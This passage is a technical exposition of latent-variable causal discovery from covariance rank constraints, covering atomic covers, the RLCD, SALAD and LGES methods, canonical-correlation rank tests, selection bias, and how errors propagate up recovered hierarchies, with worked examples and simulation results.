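If the noise is not Gaussian, low rank of this kind implies only zero partial covariance, which is weaker than conditional independence. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) proves the corresponding result for linear models that may contain feedback loops.

### What the rank leaves undetermined

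The rank gives the size of the smallest bottleneck but not its location. In the six-item example, $(\{E,N\}, \emptyset)$, $(\{E\},\{N\})$ and $(\emptyset, \{E,N\})$ all t-separate the groups. The rank also doesn't show whether the variables in the bottleneck are recorded, like study hours, or latent, like the two traits.

A single variable can also count twice. Suppose $H$ affects all the $x$ and $y$ items, $L$ affects $H$ and the $x$ items, and $R$ affects $H$ and the $y$ items. Every trek between the two groups passes through $H$, but $x \leftarrow L \to H \to y$ passes through it on the $y$ side and $x \leftarrow H \leftarrow R \to y$ on the $x$ side. The smallest separating pair is therefore $(\{H\},\{H\})$, and the rank is 2 even though the pair contains only one distinct variable. Sullivant and colleagues call this graph a spider.

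Even the complete list of ranks may not determine whether a latent variable exists. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* gives a graph with one latent variable and a graph with none that have the same observable ranks. If the latent variable has one more observed child, it can be detected from the ranks. Methods that recover hierarchies therefore need conditions on the number and arrangement of children in addition to the theorem.

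### Rank faithfulness and linearity

These methods infer a bottleneck in the graph from a low rank in the data. The theorem justifies this inference only for generic parameters, so the methods assume rank faithfulness. A distribution is rank faithful to a graph if every rank constraint that its covariance matrix satisfies also holds for every linear model with that graph.

Proportional loadings violate the assumption. If the $x$ items in the example had loadings $(2,1)$, $(4,2)$ and $(6,3)$, all three would measure the same mixture $2E + N$, and the block would have rank 1, as if only one trait existed. *Independence Testing-Based Approach to Causal Discovery under Measurement Error* (2022) describes a similar failure, where a rank drops to 1 because four coefficients satisfy $ad = bc$.

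Exact proportionality has measure zero, but that is little reason to rule it out when a common design or process ties the coefficients together. Near-proportionality, like near-cancellation, is hard to tell from the exact case, and Spirtes warns that avoiding errors may require an unrealistically large sample. Ordinary faithfulness does not solve this problem either. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) shows that faithfulness for independences and faithfulness for partial correlations are logically independent, and that neither can be tested.

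The theorem's upper bound on rank requires less linearity than its original statement suggests. Suppose the items in $A$ are linear in the bottleneck variables $C$, so that $A = \Gamma C + e$ for some matrix $\Gamma$, with $e$ uncorrelated with $B$. Then $\Sigma_{A,B} = \Gamma\,\mathrm{cov}(C, B)$, and its rank is at most $|C|$ however the variables in $C$ depend on one another. Spirtes used this argument to extend the bound to models in which the latent variables have nonlinear or cyclic relations.

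Spirtes also tested BuildPureClusters, the tetrad-based procedure, on simulated data with five latent variables and five items for each. With 1,000 observations, it found an average of 4.8 clusters when all relations were linear, and 4.5 when the relations among the latent variables had the strongest cubic term in the study. A slight cubic term in the items themselves reduced the average to 0.7. Recording continuous values as categories can have a similar effect. *Permutation-Based Rank Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Dong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this raises the rank of a block from 1 to 3, even with unlimited data.

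### Samples filtered by selection

Filtering a sample can imitate a common cause, as with the school that admits applicants by their total score on four independent skills. Dai and colleagues extended the rank theorem to such data. They assume that the variables follow a linear Gaussian model before selection, and that each of $k$ selection variables is a weighted sum of some of them plus independent noise:

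$$Y_i = \beta_i^\top V_i + \epsilon_i.$$

A case enters the data only if every $Y_i$ falls within its own set of admissible values. Add the selection variables to the graph as children of the variables they depend on. According to Dai and colleagues, the covariance block of the selected data then generically has rank

$$\min\{|C| + |D| : (C, D)\ \text{t-separates}\ A \cup Y\ \text{from}\ B \cup Y\} - k.$$

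The subtraction comes from conditioning. If selection fixes each $Y_i$ at one exact value and all noise is Gaussian, the covariance after selection is $\Sigma_{A,B} - \Sigma_{A,Y}\Sigma_{Y,Y}^{-1}\Sigma_{Y,B}$. By row operations, its rank is $k$ less than the rank of the block with rows $A \cup Y$ and columns $B \cup Y$. In the school example, $(\{Y\},\{Y\})$ is the smallest pair that separates two skills from the other two, so the rank is $2 - 1 = 1$. A common cause of the four skills gives the same ranks, but in some larger graphs, including variants of the spider, ranks can distinguish selection from latent variables.

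The formula can fail when several selections admit ranges of values. Let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ be independent standard Gaussians, and keep a case only if $X_1 + X_2 > 0$ and $X_2 + X_3 > 0$. For rows $X_1, X_2$ and columns $X_2, X_3$, the formula gives rank $3 - 2 = 1$. But in the selected data, the expected values of $X_1$ and of $X_3$ given $X_2$ are both the same nonlinear function $g(X_2)$. The determinant of the block is therefore

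$$\mathrm{cov}(g, X_2)^2 - \mathrm{var}(g)\,\mathrm{var}(X_2) < 0,$$

and the rank is 2. $X_1$ and $X_3$ are still independent given $X_2$, but the covariances no longer show it.

Dai and colleagues apply the formula to the one-factor model, in which every item has a single latent parent. They assume that each latent variable has at least two items and that selection acts on the latent variables. They state that two sets of latent variables $A$ and $B$ are independent given a third set $C$ in the selected data exactly when a certain block of item covariances has rank $|C|$. The block's rows are the items of $A$ and some items of $C$, and its columns are the items of $B$ and other items of $C$. These ranks can replace independence tests in Fast Causal Inference (FCI), an algorithm that allows for both hidden common causes and selection. The counterexample also applies here if $X_1$, $X_2$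 and $X_3$ are latent traits, so the equivalence is not guaranteed under several selections.

In simulations with 5 to 20 latent variables and up to four selections, the rank-based version of FCI made fewer errors than three existing methods. Each selection retained only the middle fifth of its range, which keeps the conditional expectations close to linear. The rank-based version had an advantage because it was given all the items and the latent variable each one measured, while the other methods were given one item per latent variable.

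Dai and colleagues applied the method to the World Values Survey and found signs that social trust influenced who was in the Canadian, Chinese and German samples. They suggest that trusting people are more willing to complete a questionnaire. In the Big Five data they found possible selection on agreeableness, which earlier researchers had not considered when analyzing the same answers.

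## Linear hierarchies recovered from rank constraints

A rank shows the size of a bottleneck but not its place in the graph, so recovering a hierarchy from ranks requires conditions that tie each low rank to a single source. Huang, Low and colleagues give such conditions in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints*. Most earlier methods for hierarchies assumed a tree, in which exactly one path joins any two variables. A matrix-decomposition method from 2013 allowed several paths, but only if every arrow joined adjacent layers. Huang and colleagues allow several paths, arrows that skip layers, and latent variables with no observed children. Their model is linear with independent noise, and only latent variables can be causes.

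### Atomic covers

A covariance block can reveal a bottleneck of $k$ latent variables only if it has at least $k+1$ variables on each side. The definition of an atomic cover follows this count. A set of $k$ latent variables is an atomic cover if

- it has at least $k+1$ pure children, which may be latent or observed;
- it has at least $k+1$ further neighbours, which may be parents or more children;
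- it does not split into two smaller covers that between them account for all its pure children.

Plasticity fails this test if extraversion and openness are its only neighbours, because a single latent variable needs at least four. It would pass with two more traits below it. A trait with one latent parent needs only three answers, because the parent counts as the fourth neighbour.

A pure child of a set of latent variables may depend on only some of them, which complicates the count. Suppose two answers reflect extraversion alone and two reflect both extraversion and neuroticism. The first two together count once because they carry information about only one latent variable, so the pair of traits has three effective children instead of four. Huang and colleagues call this number the effective cardinality. In general, children that depend on only $j$ of the $k$ latent variables together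 count at most $j$ times.

Some covers must contain two or more latent variables because rank constraints cannot distinguish between those that have all the same neighbours, such as two traits that both affect every answer.

### The condition on the whole graph

Huang and colleagues place three requirements on the graph, in addition to rank faithfulness:

1. Every latent variable belongs to at least one atomic cover.
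2. If two covers share pure descendants, one of them contains the other or lies among the other's pure descendants.
3. If a cover of size $k$ stands in the middle of a chain or fork of three covers, it has $2k$ neighbours besides the other two. If it is also a common effect of other covers, those parents do not count.

The first requirement excludes any latent variable with too few children, such as plasticity with two traits. The second excludes covers that partly overlap. For instance, the pairs $\{L_3, L_4\}$ and $\{L_4, L_5\}$ cannot share a pure descendant, because neither pair contains the other or descends from it. The third is needed only to decide which covers have an arrow between them.

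These requirements are weaker than those of earlier methods in one respect, because the children of a latent variable may themselves be latent. A hierarchy can therefore have levels with no direct connection to an observed variable. Methods based on the tetrad equations needed three observed children per latent variable, and others needed $2k$ or $3k$ observed children for a set of $k$ latent variables.

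### How answers stand in for latent variables

The method needs ranks between latent variables, but the data contain only answers. Suppose plasticity has variance 1 and four traits below it, $T_1$ to $T_4$, with loadings 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The covariance of two traits is the product of their loadings, so the block with rows $T_1, T_2$ and columns $T_3, T_4$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.48&0.40\\0.42&0.35\end{pmatrix}.$$

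Its determinant is $0.168 - 0.168 = 0$, and its rank is 1. This is the tetrad equation one level up.

Now let $X_A$ be the observed pure descendants of a latent set $A$, and $X_B$ those of another latent set $B$. In a linear model $X_A = \Gamma_A A + e_A$ and $X_B = \Gamma_B B + e_B$, where each remainder is uncorrelated with everything on the other side. Therefore

$$\Sigma_{X_A,X_B} = \Gamma_A\,\Sigma_{A,B}\,\Gamma_B^\top.$$

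If $\Gamma_A$ and $\Gamma_B$ each have linearly independent columns, multiplying by these matrices leaves the rank unchanged. With two answers per trait, the 4 by 4 block of answers has rank 1, just like the 2 by 2 block of traits. The answers therefore reveal the rank of the trait block even though the trait covariances are unknown. The columns can be independent only if each set of latent variables has at least as many observed descendants as it has variables.

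This lets the algorithm build the graph from the bottom up. Once it has placed a latent variable above some answers, it can include that variable in further tests by using those answers in its place.

### The cluster search and its error

The following graph, adapted from an example by Huang and colleagues, has two levels of latent variables. The upper level is a chain, $L_1 \to L_2 \to L_3$, and each $L_i$ has one observed child, $p_i$. The lower level consists of two pairs. $A_1$ and $A_2$ are children of $L_1$, and both affect the answers $a_1$ to $a_5$. $B_1$ and $B_2$ are children of $L_3$, and both affect $b_1$ to $b_5$.

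The algorithm starts with $k = 1$. It compares sets of $k+1$ variables with all the remaining ones, looking for blocks of rank $k$. When it finds such sets, it merges those that overlap, gives each resulting cluster $k$ latent parents, replaces the children with these parents, and returns to $k = 1$. If it finds none, it raises $k$ by one.

No pair of answers passes at $k = 1$. For example, $\{p_1, p_2\}$ has rank 2 because $L_1$ connects $p_1$ to the $a$ answers and $L_3$ connects $p_2$ to the $b$ answers. At $k = 2$, any three of the $a$ answers pass, since $A_1$ and $A_2$ separate them from everything else. Merging these sets gives the correct cluster of five with two latent parents, and the $b$ answers form the other correct cluster.

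But $\{p_1, p_2, p_3\}$ passes too. Every trek from these three answers to the others goes through $L_1$ or $L_3$, so the rank is 2. The algorithm therefore gives them two latent parents, $F_1$ and $F_2$, which do not exist. When it returns to $k = 1$, it places one latent variable, $D$, above the $A$ pair and another, $E$, above the $B$ pair, and connects both $D$ and $E$ to $F_1$ and $F_2$.

The algorithm makes this mistake because it has not yet replaced the $a$ answers with $A_1$ and $A_2$. If it had, it would have found that $L_1$ alone separates $p_1$, $A_1$ and $A_2$ from the rest. But it needs $k = 2$ to find the $A$ pair, and at $k = 2$ the false cluster also passes. Huang and colleagues call $\{p_1, p_2, p_3\}$ a bond set, meaning that the latent variables that separate it from the other answers also separate some of those answers from one another, here the $a$ answers from the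 $b$ answers. They prove that bond sets are the only source of wrong clusters.

### Repairing the clusters

The algorithm cannot identify which clusters are bond sets, so it revisits every cover. For each one, it deletes the cover and its parents, then repeats the cluster search on the cover's children, siblings and grandparents. This works because the lower covers, which were missing when the error occurred, are now available.

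When it revisits $D$, it deletes $D$ and the $F$ pair, leaving the $A$ pair, $E$, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. The search then proceeds from right to left:

1. $E$ and $p_3$ have rank 1 against the rest, because $L_3$ separates them, so the algorithm gives them a latent parent.
2. That parent and $p_2$ have rank 1 against the $A$ pair and $p_1$, which reveals $L_2$.
3. The estimated $L_2$ and $p_1$ have rank 1 against the $A$ pair, which reveals $L_1$. The algorithm connects it to the $A$ pair.

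One superfluous variable remains because $E$ is still between the estimated $L_3$ and the $B$ pair. Revisiting $E$ replaces $E$ and the estimated $L_3$ with a single latent variable connected to $L_2$, $p_3$ and the $B$ pair, which makes the graph correct.

The procedure succeeds on this graph even though $L_2$ has three neighbours, one fewer than an atomic cover of size 1 requires. Huang and colleagues note that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and give several graphs of this kind.

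### Refining the edges

So far the algorithm has treated the children of a cover as independent given the cover, but they may not be. Suppose plasticity $P$ affects extraversion $E$ and openness $O$, which both affect another trait $C$, and $P$ also has two observed children, $x$ and $y$. The algorithm must determine that $E$ and $O$ are not directly connected and that both cause $C$.

To test for an edge between $E$ and $O$, the algorithm compares $\{E, x\}$ with $\{O, y\}$, using answers in place of the traits. Placing one child of $P$ on each side guarantees that $P$ contributes 1 to the rank. Any connection between $E$ and $O$ that does not run through $P$ would raise the rank to 2. The rank is 1, so it removes the edge.

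It then adds $C$ to one side at a time. The rank of $\{E, C, x\}$ against $\{O, y\}$ is 2, because the arrow from $O$ to $C$ creates a new trek, and adding $C$ to the other side has the same effect. This pattern indicates a collider, $E \to C \leftarrow O$. Standard rules then direct any other edges that the colliders determine. The test is also the reason for the third requirement on the graph, because a middle cover of size $k$ needs $k$ extra neighbours for each side of the block.

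The running time is at most of order $r(1+m)^{l+1}$, where $m$ is the number of observed variables, $r$ is the number of levels and $l$ is the size of the largest cover. With 50 observed variables, $(1+m)^{l+1}$ is about 130,000 if the largest cover has two variables and 6.8 million if it has three.

### What the theorem identifies

Under these conditions and with exact ranks, the algorithm recovers the Markov equivalence class of a simplified version of the graph. The two simplifications don't change any rank among the observed variables.

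One simplification merges redundant levels by absorbing a cover into a parent cover of the same size if the absorbed cover's pure children, or its siblings, form a single cover. For example, if extraversion's only children were one pair of narrower traits, the output would attach that pair directly to plasticity and omit extraversion. The other simplification adds edges from every member of a cover to every pure child of that cover, so an answer that reflects only one of two traits in a cover appears as a child of both.

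Since the result is an equivalence class, the output for the chain example connects $L_1$ to $L_2$ and $L_2$ to $L_3$ but does not determine which of them is at the top. The repair step relies on this freedom to redraw the graph with the cover under review as the root. The theorem does not cover the values of the latent variables for any person.

### Observed variables that cause others

The model above does not allow answers to one question to influence answers to the next, although this can happen. Dong, Huang and colleagues remove the restriction in *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables*, where any variable, observed or latent, may cause any other, as long as the graph has no cycles and every latent variable has an observed descendant. Their algorithm is RLCD (rank-based latent causal discovery).

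An atomic cover can now contain both latent and observed variables. If $t$ of its $k$ members are observed, it needs only $k+1-t$ pure children and $k+1-t$ further neighbours, because the observed members can be used as both rows and columns of the covariance submatrix. Suppose recorded study hours and unrecorded motivation both affect the marks in two subjects. The submatrix with hours and the two marks as rows, and hours and the other recorded variables as columns, has rank 2 instead of 3. Hours account for 1, and the remaining 1 indicates a single latent variable.

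RLCD first links two observed variables if they remain dependent given every set of other observed variables. If there were no latent variables, the ranks would match these links. For example, four answers that depend on one trait are all linked to one another, but the covariance block between two of them and the other two has rank 1. Dong and colleagues prove that such a mismatch implies a latent variable and that, under their graph condition, every latent variable produces a mismatch. RLCD therefore runs the cluster search only within groups of densely linked variables.

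Every latent variable must again belong to an atomic cover, and two further restrictions apply. First, no latent variable may be part of a triangle of mutually adjacent variables. For example, plasticity cannot affect an answer both directly and through extraversion. The second restriction concerns common effects, which can also lower a rank. If two covers have common effects and any of the variables involved is latent, the number of common effects plus the size of the smallest set that d-separates the covers must be at least the total number of variables in the two covers. Two independent traits therefore cannot share exactly one answer, although two traits with a common parent can.

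With these restrictions, RLCD recovers the Markov equivalence class up to the same two simplifications. If there are no latent variables, its output matches that of PC, a standard algorithm for fully observed data. If no observed variables are adjacent, its output matches that of Huang and colleagues' method. In simulations, RLCD was more accurate than five earlier methods on every type of graph tested.

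When applied to the fifty Big Five statements, RLCD put most statements about the same trait in the same cluster. It also drew arrows between latent variables and between individual statements about openness. Dong and colleagues read this as reconciling two theories of personality, one in which traits cause answers and one in which answers influence each other. However, the arrows between statements are weak evidence for the second theory, because two statements with similar wording may share a small cause of their own. A latent variable with only two children is too small to form an atomic cover, so RLCD may draw a direct arrow between the statements instead.

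### Five questionnaires with published scoring keys

*How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (October 2026) used RLCD in CausalBridge, a system that names unlabelled variables. CausalBridge recovers a causal graph from the measurements without using any text. It then infers the missing names from the known names of other variables and their positions in the graph. For questionnaires, it runs RLCD but replaces the first stage with a faster search.

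Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, who built the system, compared its graphs with the published scoring keys of five questionnaires, which list the items meant to measure each trait. The questionnaires were DASS (depression, anxiety and stress), HEXACO (personality), KIMS (mindfulness), RIASEC (vocational interests) and the World Values Survey. In the table, "items reached" are those below at least one recovered latent variable. To compute purity, the researchers matched each recovered variable to the trait that most of its items belong to in the key, then averaged the share of items belonging to the matched trait.

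| Questionnaire | Traits in the key | Latent variables recovered | Items reached | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASS | 3 | 9 | 40 of 42 | 0.86 |
| HEXACO | 24 | 25 | 64 of 240 | 0.80 |
| KIMS | 4 | 11 | 29 of 39 | 0.88 |
| RIASEC | 6 | 13 | 28 of 48 | 0.95 |
| World Values Survey | 7 | 12 | 21 of 21 | 0.53 |
| All five | 44 | 70 | 182 of 390 | – |

HEXACO has the closest match in the number of traits, but the match is misleading because the 25 recovered variables cover only about a quarter of the items. The other items have no latent parent. On DASS, KIMS and RIASEC, the algorithm split the published traits into smaller groups. Six of the nine DASS groups each contain items from only one trait, and the other three mix anxiety and stress items. On the World Values Survey, the groups combine items from different published traits, and the largest group has eight items, while a typical trait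 has about three.

This is reasonable evidence that ranks can recover groups of items with a common subject, since the algorithm had no access to the wording. It is much weaker evidence that the latent variables are causes. A scoring key records what the designers intended to measure, so comparing the groups with it cannot confirm or refute a causal graph. The extra DASS groups could be real components of anxiety and depression, sets of similarly worded items, or errors caused by treating answers on a short scale as linear. Small groups also tend to have high purity, because the purity of a two-item group is always at least one half.

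The counts and purities measure only which items belong together, so they do not test the hierarchy either. They do not show whether the 34 edges RLCD found between latent variables match HEXACO's key, which places six broad domains above its 24 traits.

Zhang and colleagues also report that CausalBridge names latent variables about as accurately with the recovered graphs as with the scoring keys. This does not imply that the graphs are similar, because the system names different sets of variables in the two cases. It has to name 52 published variables with the keys, including the broader ones above the traits, and 70 variables with the recovered graphs, where several can share one correct answer. For example, "Panic symptoms" and "Anxiety about social interactions" both counted as correct names for DASS anxiety.

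The true graph is known only for the study's simulated robot arms, where every variable is observed and CausalBridge uses a different search algorithm. The graphs recovered there contained about a quarter of the true edges.

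## Testing rank on limited data, and how errors pass up the hierarchy

The rank theorems assume exact covariances. A sample covariance matrix contains random error, so its blocks almost always have full rank, even when the true rank is 1. A search algorithm therefore has to test whether each block is close enough to low rank. It runs many of these tests, and later ones depend on the results of earlier ones.

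### Canonical correlations

The usual test uses canonical correlations. For a block with $p$ variables as rows and $q$ as columns, the first canonical correlation, $\alpha_1$, is the largest possible correlation between a weighted sum of the row variables and a weighted sum of the column variables. Each later $\alpha_i$ is the largest correlation between two such sums that are uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, which gives $\min(p,q)$ correlations in total. Written in terms of these sums, the block is diagonal with the $\alpha_i$ as its entries, so its rank is the number of nonzero $\alpha_i$.

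If the true rank is $r$, the correlations beyond the $r$-th are zero in the population and should be small in a sample. With $N$ cases, the test statistic is

$$-\Big(N - \frac{p+q+3}{2}\Big)\sum_{i=r+1}^{\min(p,q)} \ln(1-\alpha_i^2).$$

If the data are Gaussian and the $p \times q$ block has rank $r$, the test statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(p-r)(q-r)$ degrees of freedom. This is also the number of independent equations that rank $r$ imposes on the block. For a $2 \times 2$ block of rank 1, there is one degree of freedom, which corresponds to the single tetrad equation.

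*Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis* (Winkler, Renaud and colleagues, 2020) gives the test in this form, with $k$ in place of $r+1$. *A technical review of canonical correlation analysis for neuroscience applications* has the same starting point and degrees of freedom. But in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints*, the printed sum runs from 1 to $\max(p,q)$. There are only $\min(p,q)$ canonical correlations, and starting at 1 includes those that rank $r$ allows to be large.

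For four answers with one common cause and loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the canonical correlations between the first two answers and the last two are 0.72 and 0. With 500 cases, the printed sum gives a statistic of about 362, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the test would reject rank 1 even though it is the true rank. The correct sum includes only the second correlation and gives a value near zero. The printed limits are probably a misprint, because a program that used them would reject almost every correct cluster, and the method found most of them in the published simulations.

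The test should reject rank 1 when two answers measure one trait and two measure another. If the loadings are the same, the traits have a correlation of 0.5, and each side of the block has one answer for each trait, the canonical correlations are 0.74 and 0.33. The test statistic at 500 cases is then about 59. Winkler and colleagues caution that the test is sensitive to departures from normality, especially outliers.

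### Weaker evidence at higher levels

Suppose every arrow in a tree has a standardised weight of 0.7. Two leaves whose nearest common ancestor is one level up correlate at $0.7^2 = 0.49$. If the ancestor is two levels up, the correlation is $0.7^4 = 0.24$, and at three levels it is $0.7^6 = 0.12$. The sampling error of a small correlation is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 500 cases that is 0.045, over a third of the correlation at three levels.

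The rank test is affected even more, because it depends on differences between correlations. With two leaves below one latent variable, two below its sibling, and one leaf from each pair again on each side, the true rank is 2. If the test fails to reject rank 1, the search will give a common parent to two leaves that should be in separate groups. The table shows how often the test rejects rank 1 at the 5% level, under a normal approximation.

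| Levels from leaf to nearest common ancestor in each pair | Correlation within a pair | Second canonical correlation | Chance of rejecting rank 1 with 500 cases | Cases needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.33 | nearly 100% | 95 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 87% | 540 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 30% | 2,600 |

Each level multiplies the required sample by about five. Using many leaves at once reduces the required sample. If each trait has ten answers with loadings of 0.7, the total scores of two sibling traits correlate at 0.44, whereas single answers, one from each trait, correlate at 0.24. Huang and colleagues' search combines answers in this way, since it tests a latent variable through all the answers below it. But this helps only if the search has already grouped the answers correctly.

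### One wrong merge

Let $U$ and $V$ be latent variables with an arrow from $U$ to $V$. The traits $A$, $B$ and $C$ are children of $U$, and the traits $D$, $E$ and $F$ are children of $V$. Each trait takes one of three values, such as $c_1, c_2, c_3$ for $C$. Suppose that one test gives the wrong result.

1. The search tests pairs of answers against all the others. Every pair from a single trait passes, as it should. The pair $\{c_1, d_1\}$ has rank 2 but passes as well, because both answers reflect their traits only weakly.
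2. The search merges overlapping groups. Since $\{c_1, d_1\}$ overlaps both the $C$ answers and the $D$ answers, all six end up in one cluster with a single latent parent, $M$.
3. At the next level, $A$ and $B$ have rank 1 against the rest and receive a parent, which is $U$. $E$ and $F$ receive $V$. $M$ fits under neither, because half its answers depend on $U$ through $C$ and the other half on $V$ through $D$.
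4. The search then compares $M$ and $V$ with $A$ and $B$. Every connection between the two sides passes through $U$, so the rank is 1, and $M$ and $V$ receive a new parent, $T$, linked to $U$.

The true graph contains neither $M$ nor $T$. The true graph and the output both have eight latent variables, so comparing the totals does not reveal the error. Every test after the first step gave the correct rank. The repair stage of the search does not correct the error, because it repeats the test of $\{c_1, d_1\}$ on the same data.

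Wrongly rejecting a low rank is often less harmful than wrongly accepting one, because merging overlapping sets can correct some false rejections but can also join two clusters after a single false acceptance. For example, if $\{a_1, a_2\}$ wrongly fails the rank test, $\{a_1, a_3\}$ and $\{a_2, a_3\}$ still overlap and merge into the correct cluster.

### The burden of many tests

At a 5% error rate, 60 independent tests of correct hypotheses have a $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or 95%, chance of at least one false rejection. Just 18 answers, as in the example above, form 153 pairs. Rank tests within a search are not independent because they share data, which changes the exact figure but does not remove the problem.

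A stricter threshold reduces false rejections but makes false merges more likely. Dividing the 5% rate among 60 tests keeps the chance of any false rejection at most 5%, but it also lowers the chance of detecting the true rank of 2 in the second row of the table from 87% to 41%.

### Accuracy in simulations

Huang and colleagues tested their search on simulated trees and on more general hierarchies. The table gives the average share of clusters recovered with Gaussian noise, where a cluster counts as recovered only if every member is correct.

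| Cases | Hierarchies: clusters of observed variables | Hierarchies: all clusters | Trees: clusters of observed variables | Trees: all clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 70% | 60% | 89% | 79% |
| 5,000 | 83% | 69% | 100% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 73% | 100% | 89% |

"All clusters" includes groups of latent variables, which lower the average at every sample size. In the trees, the search recovered every bottom cluster from 5,000 cases but still made mistakes higher up, which fits the calculation above. Results were similar with uniform noise, so this departure from normality had little effect on accuracy, though uniform noise produces no outliers.

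These conditions were favourable, because the causal coefficients had sizes between 0.5 and 5 and the smallest sample was 2,000, about six times the size of the test-anxiety survey that Silva and colleagues analysed. In the general hierarchies, the share of wrong entries in the table of connections also fell little with more data, from 11% at 2,000 cases to 10% at 10,000. A method designed for trees had 18% of entries wrong even though it recovered none of the clusters in these graphs, so even a poor graph can score well on this measure.

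### A permutation test for answers in categories

Recording answers in a few categories can raise the rank of a block. One possible remedy is to estimate the correlations between the continuous variables assumed to lie behind the answers, then apply the usual rank test. But these estimates are noisier than ordinary correlations. Dong and colleagues show that the test statistic no longer follows the chi-squared distribution, and that most p-values are close to zero even when the null hypothesis is true.

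Their replacement, the Mixed data Permutation-based Rank Test (MPRT), shuffles the data to find the statistic's distribution, estimating how large the remaining canonical correlations would be if the two sides had no further connection. Shuffling the respondents on one side is not enough because, as Winkler and colleagues explain, this destroys all association between the sides, whereas rank $r$ allows $r$ real connections. The variation behind those connections would distort the comparison.

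MPRT therefore estimates the underlying correlations, calculates the canonical sums, and sets aside the first $r$ pairs. It then shuffles the answers on one side and computes the statistic from the remaining pairs. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the statistic is at least as large as in the real data.

Dong and colleagues ran 3,000 simulated trials for each comparison, with some variables divided into three categories. At a nominal 5% level, MPRT rejected true hypotheses about 5% of the time. The usual test did not keep its error rate to that level, whether it used the category codes or the estimated correlations. They also used MPRT to test conditional independence in PC, the standard search for graphs without latent variables. The F1 score in the next table combines the share of reported edges that are correct with the share of true edges that are found. A perfect score is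 1. Fisher's z-test is the usual test of partial correlation.

| Cases | PC with MPRT | PC with Fisher's z-test |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The ordinary rank test did slightly worse with more data, probably because a larger sample makes it easier to detect the dependence that the categories introduce. The same problem can arise with real questionnaires. Dong and colleagues took thirteen statements from the large Big Five data set and had to lower the ordinary test's significance level to about $10^{-10}$ before the search found any structure. With MPRT, the search found two latent variables behind the openness statements and two behind the neuroticism statements.

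MPRT assumes that the variables behind the categories are jointly Gaussian, or at least have a known distribution. No theory yet shows how often it detects a rank that is too high. It also does not prevent one wrong decision from affecting later ones.

### Scoring whole graphs

Error propagation is less of a concern if a method compares complete graphs. SALAD, the method in *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models*, gives each candidate graph the score

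$$-\log(\text{best likelihood}) + \frac{\log N}{2}\,\dim(\mathcal G)$$

and selects the graph with the lowest. The dimension $\dim(\mathcal G)$ is the number of free parameters that affect the observed covariances. Usually this is the number of edges plus the number of observed variables. But if $k$ latent variables have the same parents and children, they can be rotated into one another, and SALAD subtracts $k(k-1)/2$.

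In the earlier example, a graph that puts the $C$ and $D$ answers under one parent would have to fit all their correlations at once. It would fail to fit the correlations among the strong answers $c_2, c_3, d_2, d_3$, even if $c_1$ and $d_1$ were uninformative.

The next table compares F1 scores for the edges of simulated hierarchies, ignoring their direction.

| Cases | SALAD | Rank-based search of Huang and colleagues |
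|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 3,000 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

SALAD was more accurate with 100 cases than the rank-based search was with 10,000. But SALAD searches only graphs that meet the identifiability conditions, and all the true graphs in the simulation met them. The results do not show how it would perform on data from graphs that violate them.

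Its main drawback is computing time. For models with one latent parent per observed variable, the exact search took about 9 minutes with 10 observed variables and 45 minutes with 11, using 16 processors. The rank-based search generally finished within a minute. Another drawback is that the consistency proof covers a different score from the likelihood score, one that picks the graph of lowest dimension among those that reproduce the covariances exactly. The usual justification for the likelihood score may not apply to models with latent variables.

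In *Score-based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Causal Models*, Dong, Ng and colleagues (2025) avoid scoring every graph. The class they consider contains more than $3 \times 10^8$ graphs with 10 observed variables and about $2 \times 10^{13}$ with 11. Their algorithm, LGES, uses the score to change the graph step by step. They prove that it finds the correct Markov equivalence class as the amount of data goes to infinity, provided each group of latent variables has at least twice as many observed children as members. The theorem therefore does not cover a variable such as plasticity, which has only latent children.

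### Guarantees for finite samples

The correctness theorems for RLCD, SALAD, LGES and Huang and colleagues' search all assume unlimited data, so they do not establish how many cases are enough.

For trees, Anandkumar, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2011), in *Spectral Methods for Learning Multivariate Latent Tree Structure*, prove bounds on the sample needed to recover the whole structure with high probability. They assume that the expected value of each variable is linear in its parent and that every latent variable has at least three neighbours. Their method tests four observed variables at a time, with an error margin $\Delta$ for each covariance. When each variable is a single number, it pairs $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $x_3$ with $x_4$ only if

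$$(|\hat\sigma_{12}| - \Delta)(|\hat\sigma_{34}| - \Delta) > (|\hat\sigma_{14}| + \Delta)(|\hat\sigma_{23}| + \Delta),$$

where any negative factor on the left counts as zero. If no pairing meets this condition, the test gives no answer. As long as the true covariances lie within the margins, it never returns a wrong pairing.

With 500 cases from the tree with weights of 0.7, a margin of two standard errors is 0.09. For pairs that share a parent, the left side is about 0.16 and the right side 0.11, so the test returns the correct pairing. One level higher, the two sides are 0.02 and 0.04, so it returns no pairing. If the rank test failed to reject rank 1 on the same weak evidence, that result would count as support for a common parent.

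The required sample size depends on how strongly the observed variables around each latent variable correlate. Anandkumar and colleagues note that, in the worst case, this correlation shrinks exponentially with the distance from a latent variable to its nearest observed variable. That distance grows at most logarithmically with the number of variables, so the correlation shrinks at most polynomially with that number.

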